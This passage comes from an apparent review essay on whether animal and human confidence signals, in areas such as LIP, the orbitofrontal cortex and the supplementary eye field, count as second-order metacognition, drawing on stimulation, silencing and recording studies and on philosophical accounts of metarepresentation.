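These experiments make it very unlikely that the monkeys' confidence is independent of activity in the motion areas. They rule out, for example, the possibility that a monkey uses MT to choose a direction but decides whether to opt out only by how disorderly the display looks. They don't show that confidence is read directly from the evidence, with no second stage.

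That doesn't follow. Suppose that, for every circuit that uses the output of the motion areas, the current is equivalent to adding an amount δ to the motion strength c. Any behaviour that depends only on that output will then obey

behaviour(c, with current) = behaviour(c + δ, without current)

The equation holds however many steps lie between the motion areas and the behaviour. It would hold for a circuit that simply measured the size of V, and for a second-order circuit that used its own sample of the evidence to estimate whether the monkey had chosen correctly. In both cases, the curves for choices and opt-outs would shift by δ. The mapping from evidence to confidence would stay the same, because neither circuit would have any information about the current.

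The experiments can, however, help show where a second-order circuit would get its evidence. A hypothetical observer makes its choice from one sample and opts out whenever a second sample favours the other direction. The samples have independent unit noise, and the current is equivalent to a motion strength of +1.

| | Motion strength at which choices are even | Motion strength at which opt-outs peak | Opt-out rate at the peak |
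|---|---|---|---|
| No current | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Current affects both samples | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| Current affects only the choice sample | −1 | −0.5 | 57% |

If the second sample came from neurons the current didn't reach, opt-outs would shift only half as far as choices. They would also become more frequent at the peak, because the current would make the two samples disagree more often. The monkeys' opt-outs shifted about as far as their choices and became slightly less frequent. These results count against a second-order circuit with an independent source of evidence, but not against one that draws on the same motion areas.

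A second-order circuit of this kind could operate before the choice is complete. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch conclude from their recordings that the brain can use one stream of evidence for two computations at the same time. One of these could estimate whether the developing choice is likely to be right.

Kiani and Shadlen, two of the researchers who did the stimulation experiment, wrote in 2009 that their mechanism made metacognitive explanations unnecessary. But in a review with Fetsch five years later, they say that a monkey that takes or declines the sure bet is indicating something about its decision process, and they argue that it would be a mistake to withhold the word "metacognition" just because the mechanism is simple. The stimulation results are compatible with both descriptions.

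### Does the monkey need LIP?

The stimulation and silencing experiments changed activity in the motion areas, so they don't show that evidence affects the bets through LIP. A 2015 review of experiments on the visual cortex, *Playing the electric light orchestra*, points out that researchers would have to record from LIP while stimulating MT to test whether the current affects LIP's decision variable the same way real motion does. Researchers also disagree about whether a monkey needs LIP to make these decisions.

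In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into either MT or LIP while two monkeys judged the direction of motion. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity by 68.5 per cent, whereas silencing LIP did not bias their choices and reduced their sensitivity by 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically reliable.

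The injections into LIP did silence the neurons around the electrode. When the monkeys were free to look at either of two remembered targets, they also chose the one on the side opposite the injection about 9 per cent less often.

Before the injections, single neurons in LIP predicted the monkeys' choices much better than those in MT, with an average AUC of 0.70 compared with 0.54 on trials with identical motion. Yet silencing LIP affected the choices less than silencing MT did. The same could be true of confidence, and a decoder that predicts accuracy from LIP might be using a signal that has little influence on the bets.

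Zhou and Freedman (2019) also silenced LIP, but compared trials in which the choice targets were in the affected part of the visual field with trials in which the moving dots were there. Silencing LIP impaired performance more when the dots were there. They concluded that LIP does contribute to these decisions, but more to evaluating what the monkey sees than to planning where it will look. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) cites inactivation experiments by Freedman and others as evidence that LIP does more than prepare eye movements.

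In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) offer a different explanation for the weak effects. They silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, using muscimol in three and a genetically engineered receptor in the fourth. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

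In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons remained silent. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. When two of the monkeys were offered treats on both sides at the end of a session, they still strongly preferred the unaffected side, so they had learned to compensate in the task without recovering in general.

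The dots were always on the unaffected side, so the bias in the first two monkeys can't have come from a failure to see them. The bias's gradual fading within sessions is a little less certain than it looks, because the averaged data came only from sessions that began with a clear bias. Some of that initial bias would have been due to chance and disappeared anyway. But that doesn't explain why the bias also weakened from session to session.

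It is harder to say whether compensation explains Katz and colleagues' result. They looked for changes within and between sessions and found none. They also found no clear effect in six experiments with both targets on the affected side, which should have made it harder for the other hemisphere to compensate. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that they silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, so the earlier injections may have spared many of the relevant neurons and allowed the brain to compensate faster. This is plausible, but it means that compensation was too fast for Katz and colleagues to detect. Jeurissen and colleagues also suggest that Katz and colleagues' display, with its highly visible moving elements, may not have required the monkeys to accumulate evidence. But Katz and colleagues also reported no impairment with ordinary moving dots.

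If silencing an area has no effect on decisions, that is weak evidence that the area plays no part in them. Liu and Pack (2017), in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, found that silencing MT could severely impair motion judgements or have almost no effect, depending on the animal's recent training. Together, the experiments suggest that LIP normally contributes to these decisions but other areas can take over much of its role, sometimes within minutes.

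None of these studies of LIP measured confidence. An obvious next step is to silence LIP during the opt-out task and compare how quickly choices and bets recover. If choices returned to normal while bets remained shifted, the bets would seem to rely on LIP in a way that the choices do not. Silencing some other brain areas changes confidence and leaves choices intact, but those areas don't supply the evidence about motion.

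### Changing the confidence signal alone

A more direct experiment would change the activity in LIP that predicts accuracy without changing the activity that predicts the choice. Zylberberg and Shadlen found that the two lie along largely different coding directions, so the experiment should be possible in principle.

The average firing of the three groups of LIP neurons predicts the choice, and the difference between group 1 and group 3 predicts accuracy. Raising group 1 by 5 spikes per second and lowering group 3 by 5 would leave the average unchanged but increase the difference by 10. This would not affect a circuit that used the average to choose, but a circuit that used the difference to judge confidence would produce a higher bet.

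For real neurons, let a be the accuracy direction and d the choice direction, both with a length of 1. The part of a that doesn't affect a reading along d is

a − (a · d)d

With a cosine of 0.25 between the two directions, this part has a length of √(1 − 0.25²), or about 0.97, so nearly all of the accuracy signal could change.

The monkeys would have to report both a choice and a bet on every trial, as in Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's task, but each bet's position on the screen should vary. Otherwise, stimulating or silencing the neurons might simply push the eyes towards the high-bet target. The stimulation or silencing should also be brief and come late in the trial, when it is less likely to alter the decision or give the brain time to compensate.

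If the bets changed and the choices didn't, confidence would depend on a signal in LIP that is distinct from the one behind the choice. If both changed, the result wouldn't establish a distinct signal, because it would only show that bets and choices depend on the same evidence at some earlier point. If neither changed, the accuracy signal might be a by-product that nothing uses, although the manipulation might also have changed the neurons' activity too little or affected too few of them.

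An ordinary electrode could not do this, because its current excites all the neurons around it. The experimenters would have to excite some LIP neurons while suppressing others close by, and they would need a better estimate of the two directions than 9 to 34 neurons per session can provide. An error in the estimated choice direction would mean that the change affected choices too. (In a language model, by contrast, researchers can inject a signal along any direction they like.)

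Even a change in the bets alone would leave it unclear what the signal represents. Zylberberg and Shadlen's accuracy signal seems to consist mainly of motion strength and elapsed time. Increasing it might make a monkey bet as though the motion had been stronger, which would be a first-order change. Experimenters could check this by training the monkeys to report motion strength on some trials. If increasing the signal raised these reports along with the bets, the signal would probably be about the dots. If it raised the bets but not the reports, the case for a signal about the decision would be much stronger.

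## Brain areas where confidence and choice come apart

Stimulating the motion areas changes both choices and confidence. In several areas further from the source of the evidence, silencing neurons changes confidence but not choices. These results are the best evidence that confidence has a separate location in the brain. It is less clear that any of these areas represents the decision, because silencing a later stage that turns the evidence into a bet, a wait or an expected reward would have the same effect.

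Confidence can change in two ways while accuracy stays the same. Suppose an animal is right on 70 of 100 trials, and bets high on 60 of the correct trials and 10 of the 30 errors. The phi coefficient, which is the correlation between being right and betting high, is then 0.52. If the animal becomes more cautious, it might bet high on only 45 correct trials and 5 errors. It would bet high less often, but its bets would still depend on whether it was right. If its bets no longer depend on whether it was right, it might bet high on 49 correct trials and 21 errors. It would still make 70 high bets, but phi would be zero. The second kind of change is better evidence that an area carries information about confidence, since many things can make an animal cautious.

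### More opting out without the pulvinar

The pulvinar is a visual nucleus of the thalamus. In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, Komura and colleagues (2013) recorded from it while monkeys sorted visual displays into categories. The neurons' responses followed the monkeys' confidence rather than the category they chose. This would be expected if the responses simply reflected the size of V. When the researchers silenced the pulvinar, the monkeys opted out more often but categorised the displays as accurately as before.

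Silencing the pulvinar changed how often the monkeys opted out, which could reflect caution. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, point out that it might have made the monkeys less willing to take risks, or less attentive. The one-sample observer shows how a reluctance to take risks would work. If the sure bet becomes more attractive and the observer takes it whenever its sample is within 0.8 of zero instead of 0.5, its opt-out rate rises from 24 to 38 per cent. Its accuracy when it has to answer stays the same, because its evidence hasn't changed. Reduced attention is a less convincing explanation, since it should also have made the monkeys less accurate.

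Silencing the pulvinar could also change how often monkeys opt out by biasing where they choose to look, rather than by lowering their confidence. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* describes an experiment in which two macaques looked at targets of a particular colour while a drug silenced the dorsal pulvinar on one side. Their ability to tell the colours apart was largely unaffected, but they became less inclined to choose stimuli on the side opposite the injection, especially when stimuli on both sides competed. Monkeys also opt out by looking at a target, so placing that target on either side at random would help to separate lower confidence from a preference for one side.

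### Rats that wait for a reward

Experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex of rats avoid some of these problems. In 2008, Kepecs and others reported that neurons there predicted whether a rat would give up waiting for a reward after a wrong choice. Lak and colleagues then developed a task that measures confidence by how long the rat waits.

The rat smells a mixture of two odours and goes to the left or right port, depending on which odour is stronger. If it is correct, water arrives after an unpredictable delay of between 0.5 and 8 seconds. The rat gets no signal when it makes an error, so it has to decide how long to keep its snout in the port. The researchers withheld the water on 10 to 15 per cent of correct trials, which let them measure how long rats would wait after correct choices too. Each of these trials, and each error, gives both a choice and a graded measure of confidence in it,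 which an opt-out task can't provide.

As the wait goes on without water, the rat has more and more reason to think it was wrong. It should leave when the rate at which it expects water falls below k, the average rate it could earn by starting again. If C is the probability that the choice was correct and τ is the time constant of the delays, the best waiting time is

wait = τ × ln[C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ)]

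In the experiment, τ was 1.5 seconds. C/(1 − C) is the odds of being correct, so each extra unit of log odds adds 1.5 seconds to the optimal wait. If kτ is 0.2, for example, a rat that is 60 per cent confident should wait 2.7 seconds, and one that is 90 per cent confident should wait 5.4 seconds.

Ten rats behaved much as the formula predicts. They were more accurate on trials when they were willing to wait longer, even with the same odour mixture. As the mixtures became easier, their waits grew longer after correct choices and shorter after errors. One-sample models also predict this pattern, although it looks like error monitoring. Lak and colleagues calculated C from the distance between a single noisy sample and the decision boundary, so their model of the behaviour is first-order.

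They then injected muscimol into the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides in four rats. Accuracy did not change detectably in any of them, and neither did the average wait across the group. But the waits predicted less well whether the rat was right, because they were shorter than usual after correct choices and longer than usual after errors. If the rats had become impatient or stopped caring about water, they would have waited less after both.

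Four rats is a small group, but injections that missed the target provide a useful comparison. In three other rats, the injections landed too far to the side and affected neither accuracy nor waiting. In another two, they reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and made the rats less accurate.

Lak and colleagues call the orbitofrontal cortex's role "second-order and metacognitive", but they think areas involved in the perceptual decision probably compute choice and confidence together and then relay confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, the orbitofrontal cortex is a later stage that uses confidence to predict a reward. Like the opt-out task, the waiting task has a fixed reward, so it can't separate confidence from expected reward. Losing the ability to adjust expected reward from trial to trial would produce the same waits as losing confidence.

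Later recordings tested whether these neurons respond to more than one kind of evidence. In *Behavior and modality general representation of confidence*, Masset, Ott and colleagues report that single neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex encode confidence whether the rat based its choice on smells or on sounds. This finding makes it unlikely that the neurons only reflect the odour evidence. They argue that a confidence signal must be abstract in this way to support metacognition. But the neurons could instead encode expected reward, which is just as abstract, because a drop of water is worth the same whichever sense the rat used to find it.

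### Bets on an eye movement already made

Middlebrooks and Sommer (2012) looked for neurons that link a finished decision to a bet on it in *Neuronal Correlates of Metacognition in Primate Frontal Cortex*. A target flashed at one of four places on a screen, and masks covered all four between 17 and 67 milliseconds later. The monkey looked at the place where it thought the target had been, then looked back at the centre and bet high or low on whether it had been right. It got no reward or feedback until it had bet. The phi coefficients, which measure the correlation between high bets and correct choices, averaged 0.57 and 0.45 for the two monkeys and were about the same at every difficulty.

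The most informative comparison is between correct decisions followed by a high bet and those followed by a low bet. In both cases the monkey has made the same kind of eye movement to the same kind of target, so the choice can't explain a difference in firing. Middlebrooks and Sommer compared firing in the interval after the monkey reported its decision but before the betting targets appeared.

| Area | Neurons recorded | Neurons that distinguished high from low bets |
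|---|---|---|
| Frontal eye field | 87 | 0 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 112 | 4 |
| Supplementary eye field | 133 | 20 |

About one neuron in twenty would pass the test by chance, so only the supplementary eye field, an area near the top of the frontal lobe that helps control eye movements, had a clear signal. On average, firing there was only slightly higher before high bets (23.6 spikes per second) than before low ones (21.3).

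The signal began about 200 milliseconds after the target appeared, before the monkey had reported its decision, and then persisted. Fifteen of the 20 neurons also distinguished correct decisions from incorrect ones. Middlebrooks and Sommer suggest that a signal related to the decision may evolve into one that monitors it. The same pattern would also appear if the supplementary eye field just stored the strength of the evidence until the monkey needed it for the bet.

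These neurons might instead anticipate the reward that comes with a high bet. If so, they should fire equally whenever the monkey bets high, whether or not its decision was correct. They did not, and Middlebrooks and Sommer conclude that reward anticipation explains little of the signal. Their test rules out neurons that track only which bet is coming, but it is less effective at ruling out neurons that track expected reward in finer steps. If a monkey were 95 per cent sure on the average correct trial with a high bet and 75 per cent sure on the average incorrect one, it would expect more reward on the correct trials even though it bet high on both.

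### Bets on memories

Recordings can't show whether monkeys need the supplementary eye field to bet well. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues tested this in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates* (2017), using a task based on memory instead of perception. Two monkeys saw a list of four pictures, then chose between a picture and a symbol that meant "not seen", and bet high or low on their answer.

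In brain scans, area 9, in the upper part of the prefrontal cortex, was more active before high bets than low ones when the monkey had recognised one of the first three pictures in the list. For the last picture, the front part of the supplementary eye field showed this difference instead. The researchers then injected muscimol into each area in nine sessions.

| Silenced area | Bets on the first three pictures | Bets on the last picture | Bets on new pictures | Recognition |
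|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 9 | Impaired (p = 0.001) | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Front of the supplementary eye field | No reliable change | Impaired (p = 0.046) | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Injections of salt water had no effect. The evidence for the supplementary eye field is fairly weak on its own, but silencing the two areas had reliably different effects (p = 0.007). In a 2018 study, the same group silenced the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and reported that this impaired monkeys' bets about pictures they had not seen before. Recognition again stayed intact.

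This pattern is hard to explain as a general problem with betting, because a monkey that no longer understood the bets, or no longer cared about the size of its reward, should have bet badly on every kind of picture. The areas must therefore carry, or at least pass on, information about particular memories.

Miyamoto and colleagues propose that parallel streams supervise separate memory networks without contributing to recognition, but the results don't require supervision. Area 9 could receive a signal about the strength of an older memory and pass it to the brain areas that control the bet, and the supplementary eye field could do the same for a recent memory. Silencing either area would then produce the results in the table, even though the signal reflected the picture's familiarity rather than whether the monkey's answer was right. Each area's selectivity for older or recent memories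 makes this explanation slightly more plausible, because a signal that indicated only that the answer was probably right would not need to differ between them.

### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

Changing the stimulus can also separate confidence from choice. Odegaard, Grimaldi and colleagues (2018), in *Superior colliculus neuronal ensemble activity signals optimal rather than subjective confidence*, mixed dots moving in the correct direction with dots moving in the opposite direction. Studies of people had suggested that accuracy depends on the ratio between the two, while confidence depends mainly on the amount of motion in the correct direction. They therefore increased both kinds of motion, hoping to raise confidence without raising accuracy.

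The manipulation worked in two monkeys over 23 sessions. They judged direction equally well in the two conditions (p = 0.40) but opted out reliably less often when there was more motion in the correct direction. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded 421 neurons in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements and receives input from LIP. A decoder trained to predict the monkeys' correct choices did equally well in both conditions. In a separate experiment with ordinary moving dots, it had done better when the monkeys declined the opt-out than when they had no such option.

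Odegaard and colleagues conclude that the colliculus tracks "optimal confidence", which always varies with accuracy, but not "subjective confidence", which the monkey's behaviour expresses. They suggest that the same could be true of LIP, since many experiments there did not separate the two.

A decoder trained on choices can miss a confidence signal that lies along another coding direction, and Zylberberg and Shadlen later found such a signal in LIP. The main analysis also used only trials without the opt-out, when the monkeys could not express their confidence. But Odegaard and colleagues trained another decoder to distinguish the two conditions directly, and it did poorly too. Recordings from single neurons gave a similar result. Grimaldi (2018), in *Superior colliculus signals decisions rather than confidence*, reports that only a few neurons in the colliculus had a signal unique to confidence.

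If the colliculus lacks this signal, the monkeys' opt-outs must depend on a signal elsewhere. That signal need not be second-order, because separate circuits for choice and confidence could both measure the dots directly. Suppose one display contains 20 units of rightward motion and 10 of leftward, and another contains 10 and 5. A circuit that chooses by comparing the two directions could be equally accurate on both displays, if noise increases with the total motion. A circuit that judges confidence only by the motion in the chosen direction would get 20 from the first display and 10 from the second, so it would be more confident about the first even though the choices were equally accurate.

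### The human prefrontal cortex

Studies of patients suggest that people also need parts of the prefrontal cortex to judge their own accuracy. Fleming and others (2014) tested seven people with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex, 11 with damage to the temporal lobe and 19 healthy people. The three groups performed equally well on the tasks. In a visual task, however, the confidence ratings of the people with anterior prefrontal damage distinguished correct answers from errors less well. Their ratings in an equivalent memory task were normal, so they could still use a rating scale. Seven patients is a small sample, and their damage was permanent, so other parts of the brain had time to adapt.

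Magnetic stimulation can temporarily disrupt a brain area in healthy people, but studies using it have had inconsistent results. Rounis and others (2010) applied bursts of magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, while adjusting the difficulty of a visual task to keep accuracy constant. Afterwards, people's ratings of how clearly they saw the stimuli were less accurate in predicting whether they had identified them correctly. Bor and others (2017) tried to replicate this in two experiments and found no impairment.

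Bor and others excluded participants whose data they considered unsuitable for the signal detection analysis. When they included these people, an impairment appeared, but they regarded it as invalid. Excluding people also makes a real effect harder to detect, so the failed replication doesn't show that the stimulation had no effect. But it does leave the original result as weak evidence for a separate confidence system.

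Brain imaging can help distinguish confidence from expected reward. In *Gambling on visual performance*, Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2015) showed 19 people pairs of moving-dot displays. Each display came with a sum of money they could win by correctly judging the direction of its motion. They chose which display in each pair to gamble on, and at the end of the experiment they judged the direction in two of their chosen displays. Because the researchers varied the money independently of the motion, they could look for brain activity related to each.

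Wu and colleagues found that a network including the intraparietal sulcus and part of the lateral prefrontal cortex represented people's chances of success. This network was distinct from one involved in valuing rewards, which included the medial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum. This is some evidence for a confidence signal that isn't simply expected reward. But people did not have to judge the direction of motion while choosing a gamble, so they had not yet made a decision that the signal could reflect confidence in. The researchers also set each person's chance of success by changing the motion's coherence, so the first network might have responded to the strength of the motion instead.

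Two areas of the frontal lobes may play different roles in confidence, according to a 2026 conference abstract, *Hierarchical processing of choice and confidence in human prefrontal cortex*. Ge, Cheng and colleagues scanned people who judged the direction of motion and then rated their confidence. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the rostral prefrontal cortex were both more active when confidence was low. In the cingulate area, the effect of difficulty depended on whether the person was right, which Ge and colleagues interpret as error monitoring. Activity in the rostral area predicted how well a person's ratings tracked their accuracy. A connectivity analysis suggests that the rostral area receives information from the cingulate area and from parietal and visual areas. The analysis is correlational, so it can't establish that people need either area to judge their confidence.

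### When a later copy counts as second-order

Fleming and Daw give three reasons confidence can fail to match performance. Confidence may involve further processing that adds its own variability. Some of the evidence behind a choice may be unavailable for judging confidence, as in blindsight, where people with damage to the visual cortex identify stimuli well above chance but can't tell which of their answers are right. Or confidence may be based on evidence that wasn't available for the choice, as when people immediately notice they have pressed the wrong button.

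On their account, the first of these doesn't require an elaborate monitoring system. If the brain copies a decision variable to another area and the copying adds noise, the original can't be recovered exactly from the copy. The choice provides further information about the original, so the ideal way to calculate confidence from a noisy copy is, strictly speaking, second-order.

Suppose the original sample has an average of ±1 and unit noise, and copying it adds an equal amount of noise. The observer chose right, but the copy is −0.5.

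1. An area that used only the copy would put the probability of rightward motion at 0.38, and conclude that the choice was probably wrong.
2. An area that also used the choice could work out that the original must have been above zero, and that copying must have pushed it down. Its confidence would be 0.73.

An ideal observer that has only its own choice and a noisy copy of the original sample can never have confidence below 0.5. The original sample must have favoured the choice, and the copy contains no other evidence against that choice. The observer needs evidence that wasn't in the original sample to conclude correctly that it was probably mistaken.

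Most of the silencing experiments don't show which of these calculations an area performs. Silencing an area would impair confidence and leave choices intact whether the area used only the copy or both the copy and the choice. The orbitofrontal cortex and area 9 could each be performing either calculation. To show that an area uses the choice, an experiment would need the choice to vary while the evidence stayed the same.

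### Shared evidence with separate effects

When Fetsch and colleagues stimulated the motion areas, the current shifted choices and confidence together. They knew of several of these dissociations and noted that one might therefore have expected it to affect the two differently. Their result is consistent with the dissociations if choice and confidence share the same evidence and the brain processes it further for confidence.

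In the simplest arrangement, evidence from the motion areas produces V, and another area converts a copy of V into a probability of being right. A later stage compares this probability with the value of the safe option. The effect of changing the activity depends on where in this chain the change occurs.

| What changes | Choices | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The motion areas signal more rightward motion | Shift towards right | Shifts to match |
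| The copy of V becomes unavailable | Stay the same | No longer depends on accuracy |
| The safe option becomes more attractive | Stay the same | The animal opts out more, but still mainly when it is likely to be wrong |

The effects of stimulating the motion areas fit the first row. The orbitofrontal result in rats fits the second. The results from area 9 and the supplementary eye field also fit the second if the evidence is the strength of a memory rather than motion. The pulvinar result could fit the third. None of these results requires a stage that represents the decision as a decision, but a second-order area that received its own sample from the motion areas would also be consistent with them.

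The chain combines results from different species and tasks, so it may not describe any one animal. Researchers could test it directly by training monkeys to report a direction and bet on their answer, then stimulating the motion areas while the supplementary eye field is silenced. If bets depend on the supplementary eye field, stimulation should still shift the monkeys' choices but have little or no effect on their bets. If the bets still shifted normally, the motion evidence would have to be influencing them by another route.

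## What makes a signal a representation of one's own decision

Silencing an area can show that confidence depends on it, but not what its activity represents. It could be the decision, the dots, or the drink the monkey expects. Only a representation of the decision would be a metarepresentation, which is a representation of another representation. Philosophers disagree about what gives a signal this kind of content, and each position implies something researchers could look for in LIP.

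### Two propositions with one probability

Pouget and colleagues distinguish confidence in a decision from certainty about everything else. Only confidence requires a choice, though the animal need not express that choice. The brain also needs many certainties at once, such as separate ones for what it sees and what it feels, but usually only one confidence, for the current decision.

The two are easy to tell apart when there are more than two options. Suppose the dots can move in four directions and the monkey answers "up" to both of these displays:

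| | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities after the first display | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probabilities after the second display | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The monkey's confidence in "up" is 50 per cent after both displays, so that figure alone can't determine how sure it should be of "down" if it learns that "up" was wrong. It should then be 80 per cent sure of "down" after the first display, but only about 34 per cent sure after the second.

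With two options, the probability of rightward motion also fixes the probability of leftward motion. Kiani and Shadlen rely on this in their model. They calculate the log odds that a rightward choice is correct as the log odds that the dots are moving right, and describe this quantity as belief in a proposition about the stimulus. The probability that "the dots are moving right" is therefore the same number as the probability that "my answer, 'right', is correct".

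Adding options separates confidence from the rest of the distribution, but not from certainty about the chosen option. In the four-direction example, 0.5 is both the probability that the dots are moving up and the probability that the answer "up" is correct. A neuron that fires in proportion to this number could therefore represent either probability.

Pouget and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which an area represents a quantity only if a linear decoder can read that quantity from the area's activity. Without this limit, they argue, even the retina would represent confidence, because it contains all the visual information on which confidence depends. In 2016 they knew of no evidence that LIP met the standard for confidence, and they assigned confidence to frontal areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex. Zylberberg and Shadlen have since decoded accuracy from LIP with a linear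 decoder, so LIP now seems to meet the standard.

But once the choice is fixed, a linear decoder can't distinguish confidence in the choice from evidence about the direction of motion. Let L be the log odds of rightward motion. The log odds of being correct are L when the monkey chooses right and −L when it chooses left, so Zylberberg and Shadlen's separate decoders for each choice would succeed even in an area that represented only L. LIP also carries other information, but this seems to be mainly motion strength and elapsed time.

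### Above the decision or about it

Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, argues that researchers use "metacognition" both for executive processes, which monitor and control other processes, and for metarepresentational processes, which represent them. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, describe the first kind as "above" other processes and the second as "about" them. Attention controls perception, for example, but nobody concludes that it represents perception. The brain also scans unattended sights and memories for anything important. It responds to what they represent, such as a snake in the grass, and doesn't need to represent them as sights or memories.

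A circuit that uses V from LIP to set a bet certainly operates at a level above the decision. For Carruthers and Williams, that does not settle whether the circuit is metacognitive.

Carruthers and Williams don't require the animal to have a concept of uncertainty. They allow that it might monitor its thinking in a way that resembles perception, or that it might think about its own thoughts without recognising them as thoughts, as a walker can think that a dark shape in the forest might be dangerous without recognising it as a bear. Both possibilities still involve representing one's own cognition, and they see no evidence that opting out requires either.

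Their alternative, which Carruthers developed with Brendan Ritchie, draws on research into how people make decisions without talking themselves through them. In the dots task it would go like this:

1. The monkey imagines looking at the right-hand target.
2. It anticipates what will probably follow, a drink or a time-out.
3. If a drink seems unlikely, the imagined eye movement feels bad.
4. The sure bet feels better by comparison, so the monkey looks there.

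Each step concerns a target, a movement or a drink. The bad feeling is directed at an action and not at a state of mind, though people might call it uncertainty.

Carruthers has also suggested that animals have a gatekeeper that holds back an action when two competing plans are almost equally strong. The gatekeeper is second-order in the sense that it assesses the output of another process, but it might not represent that process, just as a pair of scales that sticks when the two weights nearly balance doesn't represent the weighing.

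Carruthers and Williams cite two sets of experiments in support. Capuchin monkeys, unlike macaques, made little use of an opt-out when they had to choose between two answers, and some researchers concluded that capuchins lack metacognition. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested instead that capuchins were less sensitive to risk. Beran and others then made the task riskier by offering six answers, which cut the success rate of guessing from 50 per cent to 17 per cent, and the capuchins began to opt out adaptively. This is good evidence that risk matters, but it doesn't favour one account of the mechanism, because an animal that monitored its own uncertainty would also have more reason to opt out when guessing is less likely to succeed.

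The other experiment, which Carruthers and Williams ran with Nicholson and others, bears more directly on the mechanism. Autistic adults and a matched group of non-autistic adults did an opt-out task modelled on those used with monkeys, and a task in which they stated their confidence. Carruthers had predicted that people who find it hard to represent mental states would opt out normally but judge their own uncertainty poorly. The autistic group opted out as well as the other group but was worse at judging confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups, and skill at inferring other people's mental states was related only to performance on the confidence task.

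This is some evidence that opting out doesn't draw on the abilities people use to describe their confidence. But a correlation near zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because noisy scores make correlations appear smaller. If both tasks had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.2. Carruthers and Williams also concede that people could have two separate forms of metacognition, one of which has nothing to do with mindreading, but they see little reason to believe in a second form.

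For the dots task, their account has an advantage that doesn't depend on these experiments. LIP neurons are tied to places the monkey might look, and Kiani and Shadlen could not separate confidence from the reward the monkey expected. A prediction that a look to the right will probably be rewarded is enough to explain the bets. On trials with identical dots, that prediction must reflect the monkey's internal evidence, but Carruthers distinguishes using the state of that evidence from representing it.

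### A hard trial or an unsure animal

*Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Langland-Hassan's commentary on the philosopher Joëlle Proust's book *The Philosophy of Metacognition*, discusses a related objection from the psychologist Josef Perner. An animal that opts out may be judging the trial difficult rather than judging itself unsure. Judgements of difficulty depend on the animal's own abilities, but so does the judgement that a room is hot, which nobody would call metacognitive.

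The replayed dots don't answer Perner, even though the same display led a monkey to opt out on one trial and not on another. Someone with a fever can find a room hot one day and comfortable the next at the same temperature, and is judging the room both times. Similarly, a monkey whose neurons happen to be noisier on one replay might find the dots harder to see, and opt out because of how the dots look rather than because it has judged its own decision.

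Langland-Hassan accepts that opting out may need only a judgement of difficulty, but thinks such judgements are still relevant to metacognition. The argument builds on the idea that people learn about their own minds by looking outward. For example, someone can find out whether they believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining. But they can't learn from any fact about the weather that they have no opinion about it. Judgements of difficulty could fill this gap, since a person could follow the rule "if the question is very hard, believe that you don't know the answer".

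On this view, the monkey has one ingredient of self-knowledge. A person who also has the concept of uncertainty can use the same ingredient to conclude "I don't know". This seems a fair description of what opt-out experiments establish. It implies that the confidence signal itself is first-order and becomes part of self-knowledge only in an animal that can draw that conclusion.

### Monitoring how a decision unfolds

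Proust holds that an animal can evaluate its own thinking without representing it, by relying on "noetic feelings" such as the feeling of knowing something or of being unsure. Proust (2019) argues that metarepresentation, by contrast, requires concepts, including a concept of oneself, and reference to what the first-order representation means. Proust also objects to defining metacognition as second-order, because that would settle by definition a question that research should answer.

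The essay *How does metacognition work?* (2016) sets out a "vehicle theory" of such evaluation, in which the animal evaluates what it thinks only indirectly, through how the thinking unfolds. Suppose a monkey concludes "right" after 0.4 seconds on one trial and after 1.2 seconds on another. The conclusion is the same, but the slower process may feel worse, and that feeling can lead the monkey to opt out. According to the essay, feelings would suit this kind of evaluation better than thoughts because they vary in intensity and can be good or bad, which gives the animal a common scale for comparing actions.

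LIP fits this theory well, since its activity shows whether a decision was fast or slow, and how fast its firing builds up helps predict opting out. If the brain uses these features to set the bet, LIP takes part in what Proust calls procedural metacognition.

However, speed isn't clearly a feature of the decision process alone. In the reaction-time task, the dots stay on while the monkey deliberates, so a signal that 1.2 seconds have passed could represent either how long the dots have been on or how long the monkey has been deliberating. Recordings from many neurons might separate the two, because accumulation probably starts later on some trials than on others, and researchers could estimate its start from the population's activity. If bets depended on the time since accumulation began rather than since the dots appeared, the brain would be using information about its own processing.

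Proust's model of the mechanism has two accumulators. The first gathers evidence for each answer. The second adjusts how much evidence the animal requires before it acts, based on its past successes and failures. Langland-Hassan has two objections to Proust's theory. One is that the second accumulator could just as well be described as learning how hard a question can be before answering it stops being worthwhile. The other is that a computational model could run on many kinds of hardware, so it would be a mistake to say that its later stages represent properties of neurons.

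The second objection seems weaker, because speed and consistency are features of a computation and would exist on any hardware that ran it. The first is harder to answer. If the monitoring process has the same effects whether we describe it as judging the animal or the task, Proust needs another reason to say it is judging the animal.

### Signals that correct other signals

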